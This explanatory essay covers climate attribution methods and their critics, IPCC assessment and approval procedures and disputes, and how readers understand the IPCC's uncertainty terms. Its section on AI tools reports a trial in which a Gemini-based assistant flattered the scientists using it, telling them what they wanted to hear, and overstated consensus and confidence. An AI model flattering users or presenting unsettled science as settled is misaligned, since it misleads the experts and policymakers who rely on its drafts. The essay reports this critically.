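For a long time fingerprint studies left out satellite measurements of temperatures 25 to 50 kilometres up. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* that the air there cooled by 1 to 2°C between 1986 and 2022, and that including this layer made the human fingerprint five times easier to detect. The fingerprint is clearer there because CO2 cools the whole layer, while the layer's own fluctuations are small and warm some parts as they cool others.

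Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, then asked how early human influence on the climate could have been detected. They supposed that accurate measurements of the whole atmosphere had begun in 1860, and used current climate models to simulate what the instruments would have recorded. Human-caused cooling of the upper layers would have been detectable by about 1885, or by 1894 with measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone. CO2 rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, according to KEYT. In Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, the researchers explain that the warming of the lower atmosphere becomes detectable only in the second half of the twentieth century, because it looks more like natural variability.

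No nineteenth-century instrument could have made those measurements, so the dates depend on how accurate the simulated signal and noise are. The modern cooling has been observed, although the lower stratosphere cooled less in the early twenty-first century. A recent US Department of Energy report disputed the fingerprint, but Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes*, showed that climate models can reproduce the slower cooling and that the predicted pattern can be identified with high confidence in satellite records.

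### Do climate models underestimate natural variability?

Thermometer records are too short to show how much the climate varies on its own over a century, and they already contain the warming that researchers want to explain. Fingerprint studies therefore estimate this internal variability from climate models, often the same ones used to produce the fingerprints. If those models underestimate it, researchers could mistake natural warming for human-caused warming.

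Climate models disagree about how much temperatures vary without forcing. Sippel (2021) reports that recent warming is far beyond what most models produce without forcing, but only about twice the typical fluctuation in the most variable ones. If the most variable models are right, internal variability could explain much of the warming, though this is very unlikely. The study still detected human influence after doubling the decadal variability.

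The vertical pattern is stronger evidence against internal variability as the cause than any margin of this kind. To produce that pattern, internal variability would have to warm the lower atmosphere and cool nearly all of the stratosphere for decades, and no climate model is known to do that. If the heat had shifted naturally from the ocean to the air, the ocean would also have cooled, but it has been gaining heat.

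### McKitrick's objections

In 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick published a comment arguing that Allen and Tett had not shown that their statistical method gives unbiased results, and had never defined precisely what their check tests. The IPCC had relied on the method since 2001, as he notes in *Climate attribution method overstates fingerprints of external forcing* (2023). Myles Allen replied that newer methods had replaced this one, and compared the criticism to finding a fault in a Model T Ford.

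McKitrick (2022) examined one of the replacements, total least squares. Researchers adopted it because a fingerprint averaged from a few simulations still contains noise, which pulls an ordinary regression towards zero. If the true fingerprint has a variance of 4 and the noise in it has a variance of 1, a true scaling factor of 1.0 would be estimated as 4/5, or 0.8. Total least squares corrects for this, but the size of the correction depends on the assumed ratio of noise in the fingerprints to noise in the observations. If that ratio is too high, the method overcorrects. This can happen when a researcher leaves out a cause of climate change, because the method then treats part of the resulting mismatch as noise in the fingerprints.

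McKitrick tested this on artificial data for 200 locations, where the true scaling factor was known, and ran each test 20,000 times. Total least squares usually overestimated the scaling factor when a cause was missing and the true factor was above zero. When the true factor was zero and no cause was missing, its estimates centred on zero. In a preliminary test, he also found that the method could detect a cause that was not there if the fingerprints were correlated.

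Some of this criticism is right. Li and colleagues agree that the usual confidence ranges were too narrow, and that an older method can falsely detect weak causes. But their method corrects for noise in the fingerprints without assuming how large it is, and they still detect human influence, with a scaling factor close to one. They also estimate the ratio of simulated to real variability, which McKitrick said researchers could not know. For the whole globe, the 90% range is about 0.7 to 1.2, so the usual assumption that the two are equal is reasonable at that scale, though not in many regions.

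A bias in total least squares also does not explain the 1999 result, because Allen and Tett used a simpler regression, which they noted was biased towards zero. If the control run is independent of the observations, a wrong estimate of variability is more likely to make the stated uncertainty wrong than to push the scaling factor in one direction. None of these replies fully answers the objection about missing causes. For example, Li and colleagues' three fingerprints leave out changes in ozone.

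Two unrelated quantities that both rise for a century, such as temperature and the price of bread, will appear closely connected in a regression. In *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022) examined whether this problem affects attribution. They tested whether observed and simulated global temperatures keep returning to a stable relationship, which unrelated trends would not do. Using 13 climate models, they concluded that attribution of the global trend is very likely not spurious. They also developed a way to estimate the attribution's uncertainty without control runs, which helps address the objection about simulated variability.

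The regression still assumes that the effects of different causes add up and that internal variability stays the same as the planet warms. *Improving Optimal Fingerprinting Methods Requires a Viewpoint beyond Statistical Science* (2024) questions both assumptions, which matter more for changes in regional weather than for global temperature.

### Single weather events

After a heatwave or flood, people want to know whether climate change caused it. Researchers usually answer a narrower question, about how much human influence changed the odds:

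1. Define the event, for example a daily maximum above a certain temperature, averaged over a certain area.
2. Estimate its probability in today's climate, p₁, from weather records and climate models.
3. Estimate its probability without human influence, p₀, from simulations that leave it out or by extrapolating the record back to a cooler world.
4. Divide p₁ by p₀.

In June 2021 the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, which broke the previous Canadian record by 4.6°C. World Weather Attribution, an international group that analyses such events within days or weeks, estimated that a heatwave like this one had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would have been at least 150 times rarer without human influence. A heatwave of the same rarity would have been about 2°C cooler before industrialisation.

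The 2°C estimate is the more reliable of these results. Suppose the hottest day of the year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the climate warms by 2°C. A day that used to be two standard deviations above average becomes 7 times as likely, and one that used to be four above becomes 43 times as likely. The warming is the same in both cases, and the ratio depends mostly on how rare the event was before. Researchers can't estimate that rarity well, because they have less than a century of good local data for judging a 1 in 1,000 chance. When World Weather Attribution fitted a curve to the years before 2021, the heatwave's temperature was above the curve's upper limit. The group got a usable estimate only by including the heatwave in the data.

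Single events are also harder to attribute than global warming, because there is no distinctive vertical pattern to look for and a town's weather fluctuates much more than the planet's average temperature. Climate models are least reliable over small areas, as Allen and Tett warned, and the bell curve they assumed for temperature describes rainfall poorly. The answer can also change with the size of the area or the number of days researchers choose. Heatwaves are the easiest to attribute, because warmer air raises their temperature fairly directly. Droughts also depend on rainfall and soil, and most climate models cannot simulate individual thunderstorms.

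## How the IPCC produces an agreed assessment, and where the procedure has failed

Most governments employ too few scientists to work out which fingerprint studies or estimates of climate sensitivity are reliable enough to act on. Since 1990 governments have relied on the IPCC, whose authors read the published research and judge what it supports. Governments commission the reports and approve each summary line by line. Their involvement gives the reports much of their authority, but it has also caused many of the disputes about them.

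### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

The IPCC had a predecessor, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which had seven members and three sponsoring organisations and gave advice on climate change from 1986 (Skea (2025), *Aspiring to consensus*, slides by the IPCC's chair). Its members were independent scientists who did not speak for any government. US officials disagreed among themselves about how serious the problem was, and they pressed for a body in which governments would have a say.

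The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. That December the UN General Assembly asked it to assess the size, timing and effects of climate change and realistic ways to respond, according to *Q&A*, Keating's (2026) explainer for Carbon Brief. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, wanted to bring order to what he saw as chaos in public perception of climate science.

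At first the panel was also supposed to suggest what a climate treaty might contain. After its first report, in 1990, governments gave that job to a separate negotiating committee, which produced the UN climate convention of 1992. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hughes describes how the panel's leaders have worked to keep assessment separate from negotiation ever since. The panel's rules require its reports to be neutral about policy.

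### The 2021 science report, step by step

Three working groups write separate reports, on the physical science, on the effects of climate change and on cutting emissions. The 2021 science report, which includes the chapter by Forster and colleagues on climate sensitivity, took more than four years:

1. **Scoping.** Experts met in May 2017 to draft an outline, and governments approved it that September. Governments therefore chose the questions.
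2. **Choosing authors.** Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers nominated candidates. The officers of the working group selected 234 authors from 66 countries, and another 517 people contributed shorter pieces. The IPCC does not pay its authors.
3. **First draft.** Any expert could register as a reviewer, and reviewers sent 23,462 comments.
4. **Second draft.** Experts and governments sent another 51,387.
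5. **Final draft.** Governments sent 3,158 more, mostly to prepare for the approval meeting.
6. **Approval.** Delegates and authors went through the summary line by line in online meetings that began on 26 July 2021 and lasted two weeks.

The authors cited more than 14,000 papers and other works. They received 78,007 comments, about 330 per author, and had to answer them in writing. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with each comment properly. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies, so readers can check whether the authors ignored an objection.

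### What governments can change

At the approval meeting, the chair puts one sentence at a time on a screen. Delegates can ask the authors to reword, shorten or remove it, but the authors must confirm that any new version still matches their chapters. A government can therefore have an awkward finding made vaguer or removed, but it cannot add a claim that contradicts the chapters. It also cannot rewrite the chapters, which governments accept as a whole without discussing them line by line.

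In 2014, for example, governments removed about three quarters of the text on international cooperation from the summary of the report on cutting emissions, according to Robert Stavins, who helped lead the report's chapter on the subject. The chapter kept its findings, but far fewer people read chapters than summaries.

A government that still disagrees can put its objection on record. Austria did so in a footnote in 2007 because it could not accept a sentence about the future share of nuclear power. In 2018 Saudi Arabia objected to references to national climate pledges in a report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States declared that approving the report's summary did not mean it endorsed the findings.

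Earlier research suggested that a few large delegations dominate IPCC approval meetings. *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings* (Hermansen, 2026) studied the sixth assessment and found that how much governments take part also depends on the topic.

### The dispute over chapter 8

In late 1995, governments approved a report containing the finding of a "discernible human influence" on climate. Benjamin Santer was the convening lead author of chapter 8, which assessed the evidence for this finding, including his own fingerprint study. At the approval meeting in Madrid, observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, a US industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to delay the session. Hughes reports that the panel then restricted the right of outside groups to intervene.

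In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, alleged in *The Wall Street Journal* that someone had altered chapter 8 after governments had accepted it. He listed deleted sentences, including the statement that no study had yet shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases caused the observed changes. He called this a corruption of peer review.

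Santer and about 40 colleagues replied in the same newspaper that month. They wrote that Santer had made the changes because governments and other reviewers had asked for them, in written comments and in Madrid, and the rules required him to take account of those requests. Much of the deleted text came from a closing summary that the other chapters did not have. The published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

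The historian Paul Edwards and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later examined the affair and found that the rules neither allowed nor forbade changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it. Seitz was therefore wrong that Santer had broken the rules, but he had found a gap in them, which the panel has since closed. Apart from minor editing, authors may now change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing.

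Whether the editing was proper depends on who asked for each change, which the written comments show, and not on how much stronger the fingerprint evidence has become since 1995.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The 2007 report on the effects of climate change contained a much plainer error. One paragraph stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many of them are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt nearly that fast. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine interview published in 1999.

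The procedure should have caught this. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not follow up their comments properly. The claim took up one paragraph in a 938-page volume and never reached the summary, so no delegation had to approve it. When an Indian government paper disputed the idea that the glaciers were shrinking so quickly, Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chairman, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the panel's leaders expressed regret and admitted that the authors had not applied the panel's standards of evidence.

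Pachauri and the UN secretary-general then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council judged that the process had worked well overall but needed reform. The panel adopted a procedure for correcting errors, a conflict-of-interest policy, a communications strategy and new management rules. In 2011 it created an executive committee that can act between meetings of governments. Until then, nobody had clear authority to respond quickly to a reported mistake.

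The mistake overstated the danger, so it is one counterexample to the common complaint that the IPCC always understates it.

### A report without the procedure

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a review of climate science by five authors whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen. Three had taken part in disputes described earlier: John Christy and Roy Spencer, who built the Alabama satellite record, and Ross McKitrick, the critic of fingerprint methods. The others were the climatologist Judith Curry and the physicist Steven Koonin. They began work in early April with a deadline of 28 May, and acknowledged in their preface that they had no time to cover every topic. Department staff reviewed the draft, but outside scientists could comment only after publication.

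*A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, which five researchers wrote for the US Department of Energy in 2025, concluded that warming from CO2 would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe. The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, answered with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting some of the papers they cited. In September the National Academies published their own assessment and concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. Two environmental organisations had sued under a federal law that requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership and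 hold open meetings. The department dissolved the group in September, and in January 2026 a judge ruled that the department had broken that law.

The Energy Department's authors were all known for doubting mainstream conclusions, and nobody who disagreed with them could make them answer an objection before they published. This explains the report's faults better than the small number of authors or the short deadline. Charney's group was also small and worked even faster, but its members had no common position to defend, and its estimate of climate sensitivity has lasted for more than 40 years. It is also not unusual for assessors to judge their own research, as Santer did in 1995. An IPCC chapter team can be biased too, but its members have to reply to thousands of people they did not choose.

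### Is the panel too cautious?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to underestimate changes, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and an author who wrongly predicts something dramatic loses more credibility than one whose prediction is too mild. Writing by consensus could strengthen this tendency, because a group can most easily agree on the part of a claim that nobody disputes.

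Their best example is sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the IPCC thought the research could not yet support an estimate. It stated the omission openly, but the numbers were easy to quote without that caveat. James Hansen called this kind of caution "scientific reticence". In 2013, with some of the ice flow included, the IPCC raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres for nearly the same period.

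A statement that every expert accepts can leave out information a planner needs. Suppose eight of ten experts think the sea will rise by at most 60 centimetres, and two think it could rise by 150. All ten can sign a statement that a rise of 60 centimetres is possible, but someone designing a sea wall would much rather know that two of them think it could reach 150. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, suggest that the IPCC could survey experts individually, hold votes, or encourage minority reports.

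The evidence for a general bias toward understatement is weaker than the sea-level case suggests. Brysse and her colleagues compared predictions with outcomes for only some quantities. Hausfather and colleagues found that old temperature projections were too warm about as often as they were too cool, whereas consistent understatement would have made most of them too cool. The IPCC has also become more willing to describe extreme possibilities. In 2021 it said it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 with very high emissions, although it had low confidence in the processes that might cause one.

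Critics also object that consensus hides disagreement. The rules require authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the majority's, but De Pryck and Hulme report that hardly anyone uses the option of a formal minority report on a summary. They also note that scholars who have studied the panel disagree about whether its consensus captures the full range of expert opinion or only the minimum that everyone will accept.

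The philosopher Boaz Miller proposes that agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge when they share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the experts come from varied backgrounds. The finding that humans have warmed the planet does well on the second condition because fingerprints of human influence, ocean heat and basic physics all support it. In 2007 the lines of evidence on ice sheets did not all support the same conclusion, and the IPCC would have served its readers better by setting out the disagreement.

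### Why the governments stay in the room

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that governments cannot easily disown a text they have approved, since each delegation has had the chance to object and has heard the authors answer. Reviewing the drafts also makes officials at home learn the science and settle their position, which Hughes describes as a source of ownership. Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine IPCC authors for *A Model at its Limits* (2025) and concluded that the agreement with governments is arguably a greater achievement than the review of the science. Their sample was small and mostly senior, which may have biased the findings in the IPCC's favour.

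Delegates at UN climate negotiations seldom dispute the approved findings. In December 2018, however, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report on 1.5°C, and the final decision welcomed only its timely completion.

In January 2026 President Donald Trump went further and ordered the United States to leave both the IPCC and the UN climate convention (Carbon Brief, 2026). Under the order, US agencies must stop participating in and funding both, as far as the law allows. American scientists can still serve as IPCC authors because observer organisations may nominate them, as a group of US universities began doing in 2025. Previous US governments had approved all six of the panel's main assessments, which made it harder for other countries to accuse the United States of never having accepted the science but did not bind a later president.

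### Six meetings without a timetable

Requiring consensus can also stop the work. Governments have been trying since January 2024 to decide when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment, and in Addis Ababa in October 2026 they failed for the sixth time. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, reported for Reuters that the meeting ran past its scheduled time on the last day and that many delegations from poor countries and small islands had to leave.

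The dispute is about the global stocktake, in which countries judge their progress under the Paris Agreement. The next one ends in late 2028. Many governments want all three reports before then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for the reports on effects and on cutting emissions to come later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. Governments that want a slower schedule argue that developing countries need more time to review the drafts. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four schedules still under discussion:

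| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

All four have the physical science report, which includes the findings on sensitivity and attribution, finished in spring 2028. Governments disagree instead about when to publish the two reports with the most direct consequences for money and emission targets.

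The dispute spread to the budget, because some countries thought certain spending plans favoured one schedule. Without an approved budget, the panel's staff could not have spent the money they had, and author meetings would have stopped at the end of the year. On 4 December, after three days of online talks, governments agreed on part of a budget for 2027. Skea called the agreement a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on those talks. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

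The IPCC said it could now continue work on all its planned reports. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, who helps to lead the physical science working group, called that statement optimistic and even misleading, because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. Governments put off the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. That is too late to meet the condition Skea gave in April 2026, when he warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026.

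If governments cannot reach consensus on a question of procedure, the panel's rules let them settle it under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow votes. They have not used this option for the timetable. A vote might produce a schedule quickly, but the losing countries could then disown the reports, which line-by-line approval is meant to prevent.

### Whether AI tools could help

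The volume of climate research doubles about every five or six years, and authors can no longer read all of it. IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines no decision on delivery timeline* reports that governments approved a workshop on using AI in assessments in early 2025. The workshop's background paper, the IPCC's *EDKS MA background material* (2026), suggests using AI to search for papers in many languages, sort review comments and trace each finding to its evidence.

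The same paper lists many things that AI "cannot do", such as judging the quality of a study, weighing conflicting lines of evidence and assigning levels of confidence, and presents them as permanent limits of how the systems work. Some of the items are about responsibility and would apply however good the tools became. For example, governments may not want a machine to decide which values a report should reflect. Others are predictions about ability, which researchers can test.

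In November and December 2025, Buck, Caesar and colleagues tested an assistant based on Google's Gemini, as described in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026). They asked 13 climate scientists to use it to assess whether the large system of currents in the Atlantic is stable. Most of the 13 had never published on the subject. The assistant drafted an outline, which the scientists edited. It then wrote each section from a collection of about 1,660 papers, and the scientists revised the sections in small groups. The assistant merged the sections, and a few of the scientists checked the full report. They produced about 8,000 words in 46.5 hours of combined working time, and estimated that the same job would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

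The researchers matched the sentences of the assistant's draft with those of the final report. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 (94%) had a counterpart on the same theme in the final report. Of the final report's 288 sentences, 168 (58%) had no counterpart in the draft. The 94% doesn't measure how many of the draft's claims survived, because a sentence counted as kept if its theme survived, even when the scientists corrected the claim.

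Two of those corrections mattered a great deal. The assistant had written that scientists fully agreed that the currents are weakening, and the scientists contradicted it. It had also given medium confidence to the claim that humans caused the weakening, and they lowered this to low. It had missed evidence that the currents have been more stable than researchers used to think. Each error made the science look more settled than it was, which would be a serious fault in an IPCC report. Eight of the 13 scientists also noticed the assistant telling them what they wanted to hear.

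The trial had no comparison group working without AI, and the participants guessed how much time the AI saved them. Google DeepMind built the assistant, and the scientists who used it co-authored the study. However, the AI models are now about a year old, so their errors may be a poor guide to how current models would perform.

In Addis Ababa, the countries that asked for the reports to come later wanted more time to review them, so faster drafting would not have helped. AI might answer that objection by helping small delegations read the drafts, but the trial did not include government review or approval. The panel has not yet adopted a comprehensive policy on AI, and any such policy will need the consensus of the same governments. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, predicts that this consensus will be difficult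 to reach and warns that groups with an agenda could use AI to generate rival assessments from the same papers. The Energy Department needed five experts and two months to produce its alternative, and the next one could take much less labor and time.

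## The IPCC's language for uncertainty, and whether readers understand it

IPCC authors have to agree on each finding and on a word for how certain it is. Scientists from different fields often mean different things by the same word. One chapter team might call a result "likely" because it seemed slightly more probable than not, and another because they hardly doubted it. In 2000 Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance for authors on this problem. They proposed five levels of confidence, each with a range of probabilities, so "high confidence" meant a chance of 67 to 95%. They also asked authors to record how they had reached each judgement.

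In a revised note, the IPCC (2005) recommended a separate scale of seven likelihood terms, but the working groups continued to describe uncertainty in different ways. The physical science authors mainly used likelihood, while those covering the effects of climate change mixed likelihood with confidence, according to a meeting report from the IPCC (2010). Participants at the meeting agreed on a new guidance note.

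### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines confidence as a judgement about whether a finding is valid. Report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement raise confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could reasonably give the same combination different levels. Unlike Moss and Schneider's levels, these are not probabilities.

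Likelihood is a probability, which authors can base on statistics, simulations or a survey of experts:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also write "extremely likely" for 95% or more. The ranges overlap on purpose, so anything that is very likely is also likely. Authors should use "about as likely as not" only when they have grounds for a probability near 50%. If they don't know, they should describe the evidence and agreement instead.

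Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

### One finding in three forms

The choice of term depends on how much the authors can establish:

| What the authors can establish | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Not even the direction of a change, or only processes that nobody can measure well | Evidence and agreement |
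| The direction, or a rough order of magnitude | Confidence, when possible |
| A range | Likelihood, when possible; otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | Likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | A graph or percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

When the evidence is overwhelming, authors can leave out these terms and state a finding as fact. The IPCC did this in its 2021 science report with the main conclusion, that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* describes that assessment as leaving no room for doubt.

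The IPCC could not be as definite about the amount of warming. Fingerprint studies and other methods gave a range, so it used a likelihood term and said that human activity had "likely" warmed the surface by 0.8 to 1.3°C. That leaves up to one chance in three that the true figure is outside the range. A single fingerprint study can produce a narrower range with a higher stated probability, as Li and colleagues did, but that range covers only the errors that the study's own method can detect. Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of the climate. The IPCC's wider range and lower stated probability allow for some of that uncertainty.

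Had researchers known only that people were warming the planet, and not by how much, the authors would have given a level of confidence.

### What readers take "very likely" to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 science report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability that the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could click a button to see the IPCC's table. Two more groups saw numbers printed beside each term, with one group shown the official range and the other a narrower one.

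| Term | Intended range | Median answer without numbers in the text | Median answer with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, 53% of the answers were outside the intended range, compared with 41% when it did. Some of these answers were only slightly outside it, such as 86% for "very likely". Answers were worse for the negative terms. Without numbers, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. The researchers had reworded some sentences to get enough examples, and three of the six sentences with negative terms ended up with a double negative, which probably made them harder to understand. But the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term.

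The table on its own made little difference. Of the people who could consult it, only 6% gave a range for "very likely" entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who could not.

In 2012 Budescu's group published similar results from a representative sample of Americans. Readers' interpretations varied with their ideology and their views on climate change, a pattern that had not appeared in the smaller study. Printing the numbers helped people of all views.

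The largest experiment, published in 2014, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences. In every sample, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. On average, people took "very likely" to mean 62% and "very unlikely" to mean 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Some error in this direction is unavoidable in an average, because "very likely" means 90 to 100% and readers who misunderstand it can hardly guess too high. But most people read "very likely" as about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. *Lost in translation*, a separate comparison, found that Chinese readers' answers were further from the intended ranges than British readers' and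 varied more.

Printing numbers beside the words roughly doubled the share of correct answers for the two most extreme terms, from less than a fifth to about a third, but about two thirds of readers still gave a number outside the range printed in front of them. Some may have answered with their own opinion of the claim instead of what they thought the authors meant, which would also explain why answers varied with ideology in the American survey. If so, the experiments overstate how badly people understand the words, and better wording can only partly close the gap between readers' answers and the IPCC's ranges.

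### "Likely, with medium confidence"

Confidence and likelihood measure different things. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can give the next toss a 50% chance of heads with very high confidence. Someone who has just picked up a bent coin might also start from 50%, but with low confidence. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first estimate but should change the second a lot.

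The difficulty comes when authors put both in one sentence. In 2021 the IPCC gave a very likely range for climate sensitivity with an upper limit of 5°C, but had only medium confidence in that limit. If the chance of being outside a 90% range is split evenly between its two ends, the chance of exceeding 5°C is 5%. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 70% chance that this analysis is sound, and that otherwise the chance of exceeding 5°C is 20%. The planner should then use

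0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%

which is nearly twice as much. But medium confidence does not mean 70%, or any other probability, so the planner has to invent that number. The phrase is a warning to trust the 5% less, without any indication of whether it is too high or too low.

The guidance is inconsistent about when authors may give a probability. They need high or very high confidence to give the probability of an event, but no minimum confidence to give the probability of a range. *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC* (Jebeile and Drouet, 2014) says that authors have the difficult task of combining several kinds of uncertainty. *Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood) examines how the IPCC's special reports applied the guidance. It notes earlier criticism that the fifth assessment had used the guidance inconsistently, and that the distinctions between the scales for evidence and agreement,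 confidence, and likelihood remained unclear.

The working groups have a good reason to use different terms. A physical scientist can run a climate model hundreds of times and count the results, but someone assessing carbon taxes may have only a few countries to compare, each with its own economy and politics. A probability based on so few cases would often be falsely precise. But the different terms prevent readers from comparing findings across reports, because nothing in the scheme indicates whether "high confidence" in a policy is stronger or weaker than "likely" for a change in rainfall.

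### Stronger words for easier claims

Authors can also use a stronger likelihood term by claiming less. The IPCC rated its best-known finding, that people caused most of the recent warming, as likely in 2001, very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013, and by 2021 it stated human influence as a fact. The wording of the finding changed along with the rating. *The IPCC AR5 attribution statement* (Gavin Schmidt, 2013) sets out the 2007 and 2013 versions. In 2007 the IPCC attributed most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century to greenhouse gases. In 2013 it attributed more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010 to greenhouse gases and other human influences together, a total that researchers can estimate more precisely than its parts.

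The 2021 sentence is a weaker claim than either, since it would be true even if people had caused only a tenth of the warming. The same report estimated that people had caused practically all of it, so the IPCC had not become less sure. Anyone who reads only the four headline terms will get a misleading picture of how fast the evidence improved.

The overlapping ranges also encourage caution. Authors who call a hundred findings likely have kept to the scale if 97 prove right, even though they could have used a much stronger word. They would break it only if too few proved right.

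Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern. That keeps speculation out of the summaries, but it could also keep out a poorly studied risk that nobody has yet recognised as important. They try to limit this by asking authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and by warning them against findings so general that they mean little. Authors can use the scheme to report a poorly understood danger, as they did in 2021 when they stated that sea level might rise by nearly two metres, despite low confidence in the processes involved. It is hard to tell how much of the panel's remaining caution comes from the confidence scale, because authors who write by consensus would probably be cautious without it.

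### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to print the probability range in every sentence that uses a likelihood term. In 2013 the IPCC put the ranges in a footnote to its summary. Budescu would also let authors narrow a range when the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65–75%)". In the 2009 experiment, participants gave narrower ranges when the printed ones were narrower, so readers notice the difference.

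IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the 2014 study, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, urged the panel to consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change because no government representative had raised a serious objection to the terms. The experiments tested members of the public, not officials who work with the reports, which gives his view some support. But the lack of objections is poor evidence that officials understood the terms, because people who misunderstand a word usually don't know it.

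A more radical proposal is to change the ranges to fit what people already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new ranges from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. Between 40 and 50% of answers agreed with the new ranges, compared with 25 to 27% for the IPCC's. Wider ranges do not explain the improvement, because random guesses would match the new ranges about 25% of the time and the old ones about 22%. By this measure, the British and Australian readers did little better than chance with the IPCC's definitions.

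But the new ranges have a serious drawback. In one version, "very likely" starts at 65% and "likely" covers 45 to 65%, so authors could call a claim "likely" when it was more likely to be false than true. Adopting them would also give the same word different meanings in old and new IPCC reports. Intelligence agencies already have a similar problem. On the scales Ho and colleagues compared, "very likely" meant 80 to 95% to the US National Intelligence Council and 75 to 85% to British Defence Intelligence.

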